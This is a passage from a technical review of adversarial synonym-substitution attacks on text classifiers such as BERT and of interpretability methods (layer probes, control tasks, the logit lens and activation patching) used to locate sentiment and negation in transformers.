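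GAversary does more damage partly because it is less constrained. It has no check on part of speech or sentence similarity, and it changed about 21 per cent of the words in film reviews, compared with 11 to 14 per cent for the other attacks. In one review, it changed "a powerful, naturally dramatic piece" to "a emphatic, naturally whopping piece".

The size of BERT's advantage also depends on the training setup. The poster *How Vulnerable are Pre-trained Language Models?* describes attacks that use a genetic search for synonyms against an LSTM and BERT. When the same data was used for validation and for the attack, the success rates were 93.5 per cent against the LSTM and 45.5 per cent against BERT. With separate data, they were 36.75 and 27 per cent.

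*Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Arabic Language Models* (Alajmi, Salman and Ahmad, 2026) reports the opposite ranking. Replacing words lowered accuracy by 26.93 per cent for AraBERT, an Arabic version of BERT, but by only about 5 per cent for a convolutional model and an LSTM. However, AraBERT also proposed the replacement words, which may have made the attack more effective against AraBERT itself.

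All these classifiers are small by current standards. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) mention an attack called Charmer that often succeeds against both BERT and large language models. But Charmer edits individual characters, so its success does not show how large language models used as classifiers respond to synonyms.

### Languages with many word endings

English nouns have few forms, while Polish and Czech nouns change their endings with grammatical case. A replacement in those languages must therefore fit the sentence in form as well as meaning. Walkowiak, Klonowski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Robustness in Inflectional Languages*, attacked separate BERT-style classifiers for the three languages and rejected edits whose sentence similarity fell below 0.9. TextFooler lowered accuracy by these amounts, in percentage points:

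| Task | English | Polish | Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 8.4 | 8.5 | 10.8 |
| Sentiment | 19.7 | 9.7 | 22.6 |

Walkowiak and colleagues write that TextBugger, which can misspell words as well as replace them, did the most damage, but their table shows larger drops for TextFooler on all six data sets. The results show no consistent effect of inflection. The comparison could not isolate such an effect because the languages also differ in their pretrained models and data sets, and the topic tasks have between 4 and 37 labels.

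They then looked inside one multilingual model, XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of Polish and English reviews. They built pairs of texts that differed in one noun and kept only those in which the new noun changed the model's prediction. In one Polish set, the new noun had the same form in several grammatical cases, and in another it took regular case endings. To find the connections responsible for the changed predictions, they used a faster approximation of activation patching that estimates each connection's effect from gradients.

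Five attention heads in the first layer were part of the 50 strongest connections for regularly inflected nouns but not of the 50 strongest for nouns with fixed forms. The same heads kept appearing when Walkowiak and colleagues selected more connections. These heads may process word endings, but the two sets also used different nouns, which could explain the difference.

Walkowiak and colleagues conclude that the parts of the model that handle inflection make it more robust. They tested this by keeping the strongest connections and feeding the rest with values from the altered texts. Under TextFooler, the 50 connections for inflected nouns gave 67.5 per cent accuracy, and the 50 for fixed-form nouns gave 55 per cent. But on the unattacked sentence pairs they had given 89.1 and 70.2 per cent, so the connections for inflected nouns lost more accuracy. With 75 or more connections, accuracy on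 the unattacked pairs was only 44 to 60 per cent, close to guessing. These results are weak evidence that the five heads protect the model.

### Whether the replacements are really synonyms

A flipped prediction counts as an error only if the edited text should keep its label. Jin and colleagues asked people how similar TextFooler's edited film reviews were to the originals, and the average rating was 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) argue in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* that this question is too easy, because people may call two passages similar if only a few words differ. When they asked instead whether the edits preserved the meaning, TextFooler's average was 3.28 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 means "agree". One edit changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike".

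In half of the texts TextFooler edited, a grammar checker found more errors after the edit than before. Readers can often spot the edits too. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), 378 people judged more than 3,000 original and edited texts. They recognised 60.3 per cent of the edited texts as computer-altered and picked out 52.38 per cent of the altered words.

Many of the replacements are not synonyms. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined an attack that takes synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database that groups words by sense. The attack ignores which sense applies, so it may change "I highly recommend it" to "I highly urge it". Of 26,600 replacements in news texts, only 20.2 per cent matched the sense of the original word. Among a word's 30 nearest neighbours in the word vectors that TextFooler uses,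 an average of only 0.22 were synonyms in the right sense.

These counts are somewhat harsh, because a program identified the senses and WordNet doesn't list every acceptable replacement. But people who judged individual replacements were not much more lenient. In *BERT is Robust!*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) showed people the changed word in context, and only 24 per cent of TextFooler's replacements scored above "somewhat agree" on whether the change preserved the meaning. Most attacks change several words, so the share of fully acceptable edits is lower still. Hauser and colleagues estimate it as

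Σ p(i) qⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change i words and q is the share of single replacements that people accept. At q = 0.24, an edit with two replacements has a 6 per cent chance of being acceptable and one with three has a 1.4 per cent chance. Their estimate is about 4 per cent for TextFooler and 1 per cent for BAE. It treats the replacements as independent, which they are not, although Hauser and colleagues argue that this probably makes the estimate too generous.

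Automatic similarity checks miss many of these problems. Walkowiak and colleagues found that average sentence similarity was above 96 per cent for every attack and data set. But when they used a model that estimates whether one text follows from another, TextFooler's edits to English news averaged only 69 per cent, with some scores close to zero.

### How much brittleness remains

Hauser and colleagues found that TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original, so a series of small changes can add up to a large one. They corrected this and then raised the minimum similarities. The table shows the success rates against BERT, in per cent.

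| Similarity check | News topics | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| Original TextFooler | 85.0 | 90.5 |
| Same minimum similarities, comparing with the original text | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| Words at least 0.7, sentences at least 0.9 | 11.6 | 25.2 |
| Words at least 0.8, sentences at least 0.9 | 7.5 | 11.1 |

Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity further, to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences, and rejected edits that introduced grammatical errors. With these checks, people agreed on average that the edits preserved the meaning. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0 to 13.9 per cent on IMDB, from 93.2 to 5.3 per cent on Yelp and from 86.6 to 10.6 per cent on single-sentence reviews. The search method affected the success rate much less. On the single-sentence reviews, a genetic search that made more than 100 times as many queries raised it only from 10.6 to 12.0 per cent.

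Some of the remaining flips are hard to justify. For example, BERT correctly labelled "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative, but switched to positive when "film" became "films".

The stricter tests may also exclude real errors. Replacing "film" with "documentary" changes a review's meaning but not its verdict, so a sentiment classifier that changes its label is still wrong. When Jin and colleagues asked people to label original and edited film reviews, the labels agreed 92 per cent of the time, so most of the edits that made the LSTM misclassify a review did not change readers' verdicts. Hauser and colleagues report that people accepted some replacements whose similarity scores fell below the minimums that Morris and colleagues chose.

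How brittle BERT looks therefore depends on which edits count as valid. If edits only have to leave readers' labels unchanged, attack success rates may be close to the original figures, at least for film reviews. The stricter tests suggest that a search can flip roughly 5 to 25 per cent of correct decisions when edits must also preserve meaning.

### Why the labels flip

One likely cause is that near-synonyms differ in how strongly they indicate a label, as "moving" and "touching" did in the classifier without an encoder. Hauser and colleagues counted how often TextFooler's original and replacement words occurred in BERT's fine-tuning data. The median was 736 occurrences for the original words and 18 for the replacements on news, and 4,240 and 19 on Yelp. The replacements also tended to be associated with other labels. On news, 67 per cent of the original words occurred at the highest rate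 in texts with the correct label, compared with 25 per cent of the replacements, the share expected by chance with four labels.

Attacks can also succeed without rare replacements. On Yelp, the words BERT-Attack substituted were nearly as common as the originals (median frequencies of 3,398 and 4,521), but only 36 per cent of them were associated with the correct label. Hauser and colleagues remark that such label flips would be unsurprising in a model that only counts words. BERT may therefore rely partly on the same word-label associations as a much simpler classifier.

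These counts alone do not prove the cause, because the attack selects the replacements that most reduce the correct label's probability. Changing the training data provides better evidence. When Hauser and colleagues added copies of the training texts with many influential words randomly replaced by neighbours, TextFooler's success rate fell from 85.0 to 52.4 per cent on news and from 90.5 to 29.8 per cent on Yelp. The added texts increased how often rare words appeared under the correct labels, but they may also have made BERT less sensitive to odd wording in general.

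On IMDB, Chrysostomou and Aletras had to delete 23 per cent of the tokens to flip BERT's label, even when they started with the most influential ones. TextFooler ranks words in much the same way but replaced only 6.1 per cent of them. The two BERT models were not identical, but the gap also suggests that replacements often add evidence for the wrong label, while deletion mainly removes evidence for the right one.

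Classifiers rely on a few words, which explains why so few replacements are enough to change their predictions. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler replace the same share of words at random positions instead of the most influential ones, BERT's accuracy fell only to 68.3 per cent on single-sentence reviews, instead of 11.5, and to 80.8 per cent on news, instead of 12.5. But this reliance would do little harm if the synonyms of those words carried the same label signal.

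Word counts cannot explain all of the unevenness, because they are the same for every model trained on the same data, yet the edits rarely fool a second model. BERT correctly labelled 87.9 per cent of the edited IMDB reviews that had fooled the LSTM. Some of the unevenness must therefore come from how each model learned its scores. The search also stops as soon as the first model changes its label, so many edits are probably too weak to change another model's label.

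Another possibility is that the layers amplify a small difference between two embeddings. Tuck and Verma masked single words in original and successfully attacked texts and measured how far the average final-layer vector moved. In RoBERTa and DeBERTa, another BERT-like model, it moved about 1.9 times as far for attacked texts as for original ones. The ratio was almost the same when they masked random words, so the instability affects the whole text and not only the replaced words.

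The attack may produce this instability rather than succeed because of it. The search stops as soon as the label flips, so the altered texts tend to lie near the boundary between two labels, where a small change may move the final vector further. Tuck and Verma also measured only the last layer, so their result does not show whether the difference grew through the earlier layers. A flip does not require amplification through many layers, since TextFooler did the most damage to the convolutional classifier, which is much shallower than BERT. A direct test would compare replacements that change the embeddings by the same amount, and check whether the difference grows faster across BERT's layers when the label flips than when it does not.

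## Reading the label from each layer with probes

Attack experiments record only the network's final label. To follow the label through a transformer, researchers train a separate probe on each layer and compare how accurately the probes predict the label.

### One probe per layer

The researcher runs a few thousand labelled texts through the transformer with its weights frozen and saves each layer's vectors. Every layer produces one vector per token, so the researcher averages each text's vectors or keeps only one, such as the vector for the last token or for the classification token that BERT puts at the start of each text. The researcher then trains a probe, often logistic regression, to predict the label from one layer's vectors. The probe's accuracy on new texts gives one point on a curve of accuracy by layer.

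The accuracy curve should start with the average of the word embeddings before the first layer. A linear probe on that average is a classifier with no encoder, equal attention weights and frozen embeddings. A later layer's accuracy is evidence that the transformer contributes something beyond the word embeddings only if it exceeds this baseline.

Rising probe accuracy across layers means that a simple probe can read the label more easily, not that the layers have added information about it. The result also depends on which vector is probed. Before the first layer, BERT's classification token has the same vector in every text, so a probe cannot use it to distinguish between texts. Accuracy then rises as attention copies information to that position, even if the word embeddings already indicated the label.

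### Early results on BERT

*Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar, 2021) summarises early studies, which found that parts of speech and word positions are easiest to read from the first layers and sentence structure from the middle ones, while meaning is spread over the whole network. In the paper's own probes, accuracy at estimating a sentence's length fell from 91 per cent in BERT's first layer to 44 per cent in its last, but the upper half of the network was best for detecting that two neighbouring words had been swapped.

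The embedding baseline can account for much of a probe's score. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) reports an F1 of 97.5 for parts of speech with the full BERT and 88.5 with its embeddings alone. The gap was wider for the relation between two phrases, at 79.5 against 58.8. But a BERT with random, untrained weights also beat the embeddings at labelling phrases, by 71.5 to 60.2, probably because even random mixing lets the probe see neighbouring words. A probe must therefore beat the embedding baseline to show learned processing, but beating it is not enough.

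### What fine-tuning changes

Merchant and colleagues wanted to know which layers change when BERT learns a task. They took 5,000 tokens and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of their vectors in a layer, before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of similarities. A correlation of 1 means the layer still arranges the tokens in the same way.

Fine-tuning mostly changed the top layers. In a model fine-tuned to decide whether one sentence follows from another, the second-to-last layer still correlated at 0.84 with the original model on Wikipedia sentences. A question-answering model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 of 12, while a model trained to parse grammar began to differ at layer 4 or 5. The changes were larger on texts like those used for fine-tuning.

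In a second experiment, Merchant and colleagues tested whether the lower layers needed to change. On the sentence-pair task, they could freeze the embeddings and all but the last two layers without a significant loss of accuracy. Unlike a classifier without an encoder, a fine-tuned BERT can therefore leave the embeddings almost unchanged and learn each word's association with a label in the higher layers. None of their three tasks was sentiment classification, though, so a review classifier may change at a different depth.

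Other measurements mostly agree. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019) found that attention patterns changed most in the last two layers on all but one of the tasks it tested. *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT* (2021) found that even the higher layers kept a correlation above 0.5 with their arrangement before fine-tuning. In *On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (2023), Neerudu, Oota and colleagues trained logistic regression probes on each layer before and after fine-tuning, with tasks that included sentiment. The more a layer's vectors had changed, the more the two probes differed in accuracy.

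### Sentiment in Llama models

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) probed three of Meta's Llama language models for the sentiment of film reviews and for six emotions in short texts, without fine-tuning the models. They tried twelve kinds of probe and six ways of combining a layer's token vectors. The table gives the two best results for the largest model, which has 32 layers, and the best result from the last token alone. Layer 0 is the output of the first transformer layer.

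| Data set | Best layer (accuracy, %) | Second result (accuracy, %) | Last token only (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 3 (96.05) | 14 (95.99) | 14 (95.33) |
| IMDB | 4 (95.79) | 16 (95.76) | 11 (92.73) |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 9 (92.03) | 14 (92.03) | 14 (91.83) |
| Emotion | 0 (86.85) | 0 (86.55) | 4 (68.85) |

Di Palma and colleagues conclude that positive or negative sentiment is most concentrated in the middle layers, which fits the last-token curves well but not the other columns. On SST-2, the probes on layers 3 and 14 differ by one sentence out of 1,821. Sentiment was about as readable near the start of the network as in the middle, and the last token probably peaked later because attention needed several layers to carry the information to it.

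The probe results don't include the bare embeddings. The nearest comparison is the encoder-free classifier, which scored about 82 per cent on SST, so Llama's early layers probably add a good deal of information beyond the words themselves. A fair test would be to train the same probes on Llama's own embeddings.

*Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) also reports that emotion is readable early in language models and most readable before the final layer. But *Principles of Concept Representation in Sentence Encoders* (Mohr, Dujany and colleagues, 2026) found that in sentence encoders, which are trained to give similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, the final layer was by far the best at matching paraphrases. Mixing in earlier layers did not consistently help. This is probably because a sentence encoder's final layer has to represent the whole sentence, while a language model's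 has to predict the next token.

### Probes that combine tokens and layers

Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, train a probe that learns where in the model to read the label from. The probe combines the token vectors within each layer of a frozen Llama model with three billion parameters, then combines the resulting 29 vectors, one for the embeddings and one for each of the 28 layers. A linear classifier predicts the label from the result. The aim is to detect harmful requests with the chatbot's own model, without running a second one.

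The study compared three ways of combining vectors. Pooling takes their average or maximum. A scoring gate learns an attention weight for each token and layer, using about 100,000 parameters. The third method uses multi-head self-attention, with up to 35 million parameters. The table gives F1 for ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts labelled for toxicity, and accuracy for the other datasets, both as percentages.

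| Probe | ToxicChat | ToxicChat, trained on other data | SST-2 | IMDB | Emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooling | 73.5 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 69.2 |
| Scoring gate | 80.5 | 64.8 | 94.4 | 95.1 | 84.6 |
| Self-attention | 84.5 | 72.9 | 95.4 | 95.2 | 87.7 |

Learning where to read helped most on toxicity and emotion and hardly at all on long film reviews. All three probes did much worse on ToxicChat when they were trained on another safety benchmark, so what they learn depends partly on the data set.

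On ToxicChat, the scoring gate spread its weights over layers 17 to 28 for toxic prompts, while for harmless ones the weights were highest in the last two layers, with a little on the embeddings. Meyoyan and Del Corro take this as evidence that the information is distributed over many layers, but the gate's design would spread the weights even if one layer held everything the probe needed. The gate computes each layer's score as tanh(w · v), which lies between −1 and 1, so no layer can get more than e², or about 7.4, times the weight of another. With 29 vectors, the largest possible share for a single layer is 21 per cent.

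### Control tasks

A strong probe may also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, test for this by giving the probe a second task with meaningless labels. They probed ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT, for 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

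| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and over 21 on the random one, so we can learn little about ELMo from its high score. Comparisons between layers can mislead in the same way. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2 against 96.6 per cent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise.

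Sentiment probes could do well on early layers because a probe that can identify the words can learn which ones are positive and negative, whether or not the transformer uses that information. The original control doesn't transfer directly to whole texts, because random labels for reviews can't carry over to new reviews and every probe would score at chance. A better control would give each word a random polarity and label each review by the sum of its words' polarities.

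Control tasks have also drawn criticism. *Probing via Prompting* reports that a probe reached 74.5 per cent accuracy on random tags, even though other tests had suggested it was poor at learning tasks by itself. Each random tag depends only on the word, which the model's vectors identify, so the vectors may account for part of that accuracy. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probing result, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task without help from the vectors.

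Researchers still use probes, with controls for the shortcuts they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying an internal state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Copying states from early positions succeeds more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.28 for a Llama model and 0.26 for a Qwen model, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

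### Removing what the probe found

Even when a selective probe can read the label from a layer, the transformer may not use that label. Elazar and colleagues' amnesic method tests whether BERT uses a property by removing it from the model's vectors until no linear probe can find it. Across six grammatical properties, they found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and how much removing the property harmed word prediction.

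In their results by layer, probe accuracy did not show where BERT relied on a word's part of speech. When the word was visible, a probe could read its part of speech with over 80 per cent accuracy at every layer, but removing that information did the most harm at layer 11, where word prediction accuracy fell 41 points further than after removing the same number of random directions. When BERT had to predict a hidden word, removal did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes read the part of speech well only in the later layers.

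Later layers could also rebuild what the method had removed. After removal at any of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 points after removal at higher layers. The method deletes only what a linear probe can find, so a later layer can recover the property from a more complex pattern or from related information.

The same test on a fine-tuned classifier would need to target the layers below the last one. A classifier's output layer is linear, so it cannot predict the label better than chance once all linear information about the label is removed from its input. If removing that information from the embeddings also ruined the classifier's predictions, and removing random directions did not, that would be much better evidence that the embeddings encode the label.

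### The hard decision layer

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, gave four language models multiple-choice questions and, after every layer, applied each model's own output layer to the vector at the last position. This technique, called the logit lens, shows which of the letters A to D would rank first if the network stopped at that layer. Unlike a probe, it has no parameters to train, so it can't learn the task itself.

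They define the hard decision layer as the layer ℓ with the largest value of

r(ℓ − 1) − r(ℓ)

where r(ℓ) is the average rank, after layer ℓ, of the option the model finally chooses. They used 100 questions from each of four data sets. These are the accuracies on CommonsenseQA, where guessing gives 25 per cent:

| Model | Hard decision layer | Before it (%) | From it on (%) | Final layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
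| Qwen, 4 billion parameters | 25 of 36 | 26 | 87 | 86 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 18 of 32 | 24 | 63 | 80 |
| Granite, 2 billion | 32 of 40 | 30 | 56 | 72 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 20 of 32 | 45 | 68 | 76 |

In Qwen, the average rank of the final choice jumped from 2.42 to 1.01 at layer 25, so the final choice was almost always ranked first. The jump came at the same layer on all four data sets, after fine-tuning, and with three or five options. The change was less complete in the other models. Llama gained another 17 points after layer 18, and its largest jump on the hardest data set came at layer 23.

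The definition picks out a layer for any model, even one whose ranking improves gradually, so the evidence has to come from the jump itself. Its size and stable position are good evidence that Qwen's ranking stops changing at about layer 25, but they don't show that the decision is stored there. The logit lens reads only the last position, and only information already in the form the output layer uses. The right answer might already be encoded at another position in an earlier layer, with layer 25 only converting it to a letter. The results with Roman numerals as labels fit this explanation, because the layer stayed the same but accuracy was only 57 per cent there and rose to 77 per cent by the end. Aravindan and Kejriwal didn't alter any vectors to test the explanation.

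Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, altered the models' internal vectors in a different task, where Llama and Mistral completed sentences such as "John studied hard, so he was …" with "able" or "unable". In Llama, replacing the last position's vector with one from the matching "yet" sentence began to flip the answer only around layer 15, but changes at the word "so" or "yet" affected it in earlier layers. The deciding information was therefore in the network before it reached the position where the answer appears.

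### Probes on adversarially edited text

No published study appears to report how probe accuracy at each layer changes when an attack has edited the text to flip the label. Neerudu and colleagues come close, since they probed every layer and also edited texts, but they don't report the probes' accuracy on the edited texts. Their edits were also simple, such as dropping nouns or changing characters, and they didn't search for the most harmful version. On sentiment, BERT kept 92 per cent of its accuracy without the nouns and 84 per cent with about a tenth of the characters changed.

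*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) replaces the tokens in 500 texts whose replacement changes the representation least, then measures the distance between the original and edited vectors at each layer. In BERT, the distance grew with depth, except at the last layer. But vectors can also get longer from layer to layer, which would increase the distance without changing the label a probe reads. *How Does Adversarial Fine-Tuning Benefit BERT?* (2021) probes every layer, but for grammar. In the last layer, models trained on adversarial examples kept 4.2 to 7.6 points more accuracy at identifying which words depend on which.

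The missing experiment would train probes on the original texts, starting with the averaged embeddings, and then run them on texts that TextFooler had edited. If the embedding probe's prediction changed along with the classifier's, the new words alone could explain the change. If probes stayed correct up to layer 8 and failed from layer 9, the upper layers would be the likely source of the error. Unusual wording can also confuse a probe, so the experiment would need a control set of edited texts with equally rare replacements that had failed to fool the classifier.

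## Swapping activations between sentences to locate sentiment in GPT-2

Activation patching tests which internal vectors affect a model's output, whereas probes show where a label is readable. Researchers have used patching to find where GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, turns the polarity of single words into the sentiment of a sentence. In one two-stage account, early layers register how positive or negative each word is, and later layers adjust this for context.

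### Patching one pair of sentences

A researcher can swap activations between "the movie was good" and "the movie was awful" by following the steps in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024). The researcher first runs GPT-2 on the "good" sentence and saves its internal vectors, then runs it on the "awful" sentence, overwriting the vector at one layer and position with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual. The researcher repeats the second run for every layer and position of interest.

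The choice of sentences determines what the test can locate. Both sentences are in English and judge a film, so swapping activations between them can only show where the model processes the difference between "good" and "awful". Setting a vector to zero instead would remove everything it contains, including the topic and the grammar.

A common score is the share of the original difference that the patch restores:

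restored share = (patched − awful) / (good − awful)

Suppose the model's probability of "positive" is 0.95 for the "good" sentence and 0.10 for the "awful" one, a difference of 0.85. If a patch raises the probability for the "awful" sentence to 0.61, an increase of 0.51, the restored share is 0.51/0.85, or 0.6.

However, this particular pair can't be used to distinguish the layers. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The vectors at "the", "movie" and "was" are identical in both runs, and copying them changes nothing. The runs differ only at the last position, so copying the complete vector there fully restores the output at any layer.

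Adding "from start to finish" to both sentences makes the layers distinguishable, because the words after "good" or "awful" can now pick up its sentiment. If the output depends only on the last position, some restored shares are still fixed in advance:

| Position patched | Before the first layer | After the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment word | 1 | 0 |
| Last word | 0 | 1 |

Patching the sentiment word before the first layer is the same as replacing the word. After the last layer, only the last position still affects the output. These four values would be the same in a GPT-2 with random weights, so only results from the layers in between reflect what the model has learned.

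Heimersheim and Nanda explain that copying a vector from the "good" run into the "awful" run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the positive reading, while copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary for keeping that reading. If a review contains two words that are each damning enough to make it negative, a test of necessity misses both, because neutralising only one leaves the review negative. A test of sufficiency misses components that produce a result only together, because restoring one alone has no effect.

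### Early word effects and late context effects

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) tested the two-stage account on the smallest GPT-2, without fine-tuning it. The model has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and no sentiment output, so he trained a linear probe on its final layer. The probe was 95 per cent accurate on held-out examples. He scored each patch by how much it changed the probe's sentiment probability.

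The first tests swapped positive words for negative ones in templated sentences. Patching the changed word had the largest effect in layers 0 to 3, peaking at layer 0. Across 2,000 sentence pairs, patching sentiment words had a larger effect than patching other words, by an average of 0.147. The effects varied little between contexts in layers 0 to 3, where Hatua's measure of variability averaged 0.038, compared with 0.356 in layers 4 to 11. He concludes that the early layers detect word sentiment largely independently of context.

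For the second stage, Hatua built 8,000 sentence pairs that differed in features such as negation, sarcasm or the strength of an adverb. He expected the effects to peak in layers 4 to 8, but they peaked at layer 11 for about half the categories and in layers 0 to 2 for the others. Layers 8 to 11 accounted for 46 per cent of the total effect, layers 4 to 7 for 39 per cent and layers 0 to 3 for 15 per cent. He concludes that GPT-2 handles most kinds of context in a shared group of late layers.

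The middle layers were therefore far from idle, even though no category peaked there. The individual peaks also fit the two-stage account badly:

| Type of change | Example | Peak layer |
|---|---|---|
| Strong word swap | "incredible" to "abysmal" | 11 |
| Medium word swap | "fine" to "bad" | 11 |
| Swap along a sentiment scale | "pleasant" to "horrible" | 0 |
| Simple negation | "nice" to "not nice" | 11 |
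| Sarcasm | "Perfect, amazing weather" to "Perfect, decent weather" | 11 |
| Double negation | "wasn't bad at all" to "wasn't good at all" | 1 |
| Type of film | "horror movie was haunting" to "romantic comedy was haunting" | 2 |

The first three rows are plain word swaps, but two peak in the last layer and one in the first. The last two rows depend heavily on context and peak early. If the peaks marked two stages of processing, the word swaps would peak early and the contextual changes late.

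The paper's counts don't agree either. It describes 14 categories in the data and 15 in the results, and gives the eight that peak at layer 11 as both 57 and 53 per cent of the total. "Conditional vs actual" is in both the early and the late group. Hatua also reports that layers 9, 10 and 11 were the three most important for 13 of the 15 categories, but that seven categories peaked in layers 0 to 2. These findings can't both be true if they use the same measure of importance.

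### Peaks that the method can produce by itself

The architecture nearly guarantees the early peak for word swaps, because patching a word's vector in the first layer is almost the same as replacing the word. In later layers, the words that follow have already taken in information from the original word, so the same patch usually restores less. The architecture also partly guarantees the preference for sentiment words, because words before the changed one have identical vectors in both runs, and words after it have had little chance to diverge in the first layers.

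The low variation between contexts is also weak evidence that the early vectors themselves are independent of context. Hatua measured the effect of an early patch at the end of the network, after all the later layers had processed the new word in its context. A stable effect means that swapping the word changed the final reading by a similar amount in each sentence tested. In later layers, a patch at the sentiment word may have a large effect if the word is near the end of the sentence and almost none if many words follow it, which would increase the variation even without any special processing of context.

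A patch in layer 11 acts almost directly on the probe. The effect of a patch in an earlier layer passes through more layers, which may weaken it or rebuild the original information from other positions. If patching has the largest effect in a late layer, this can therefore reflect that layer's closeness to the probe as well as where GPT-2 handles negation.

How far this explains Hatua's late peak depends on what he copied, which he doesn't specify for the context tests. He can't have copied the complete vector at every position, because that would have restored everything at every layer. He also doesn't explain how he matched positions when one sentence had an extra word. With "nice" and "not nice", for example, matching by position would copy the vector for "nice" onto "not".

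A control could separate the method's effect from the model's by patching activations between sentences that differ in a neutral detail, such as "film" and "book", and scoring the result with a probe for that detail. If these effects also peaked in the first and last layers, the peaks would not be specific to sentiment. Even with this control, the probe would be making the decision rather than GPT-2. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning BERT mostly changes its upper layers, so a GPT-2 trained to classify reviews might handle context at a different depth.

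### Negation in the middle layers

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, found the strongest signal for negation in the same model at about layers 4 and 5. They wrote 12,000 pairs of sentence openings that differed only in a negation such as "not" or "cannot". For each pair, they compared how likely GPT-2 considered the same target word t after the two openings:

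score = log P(t | affirmative) − log P(t | negated)

They then copied the output of one layer's attention from the affirmative run into the negated run, at the last word of the opening. The differences from Hatua's experiment are large enough to explain different peaks:

| | Hatua | Al Mofael and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Sentiment of a sentence | Next word after an opening |
| Measure | Probe on the final layer | GPT-2's own word probabilities |
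| What they copied | A layer's activations, not further specified | The output of a layer's attention |
| Peak for negation | Layer 11 | Layers 4 and 5 |

A complete vector in layer 11 contains the results of all the earlier layers, while an attention output contains only what one layer has moved from other positions. For example, attention in layer 5 could move information about "not" to the last word, where it would affect the prediction through every later layer. Patching attention outputs would then show a peak in the middle layers, while patching complete vectors at the last word would show a curve that rises across the layers.

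The negation result is also questionable. Al Mofael and colleagues count a positive score as a failure to understand negation. On sentences about capital cities, every example failed and the average score was 2.04, meaning the target word was about 7.7 times as likely after the affirmative opening as after the negated one. But if the target is the true answer, such as "France" after "Paris is the capital of", a model that handles "not" correctly should also have a positive score.

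The patches also moved the score in an unexpected direction. Copying everything from the affirmative run would make the two runs identical and the score zero. On sentences about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", the average score was +0.96, so transferring the affirmative reading should have lowered it. Patching the two most influential attention heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5, raised it instead, as did setting the top-ranked heads to zero. These heads affect GPT-2's predictions, but it's unclear whether they carry the affirmative meaning. On a separate set of 360 more natural sentence pairs, zeroing the heads lowered the average only from 0.762 to 0.755.

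Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert (2026), in *How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?*, also studied GPT-2 but found important contributions later in the network. They gave it prompts such as "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is not" and checked whether it preferred "good" to "bad" as the next word. Using the logit lens, they saw successful and failed cases diverge from about layer 6 onward. The largest contributions to success came in layers 8 to 10. Some came from attention heads that copy "good" to the end of the prompt, which gives the right answer here but would give the wrong one without "not". A late peak can therefore come from choosing the next word as well as from interpreting the negation.

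### A single direction for sentiment

Patching a complete vector also transfers everything else in which the two words differ. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, copied only the part that lies along one direction. If d is a vector of length 1 pointing from negative to positive sentiment, the patched vector is

v_new = v − (v · d) d + (v_source · d) d

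If v · d is −3 in the "awful" run and +4 in the "good" run, the patch changes the −3 to +4 and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

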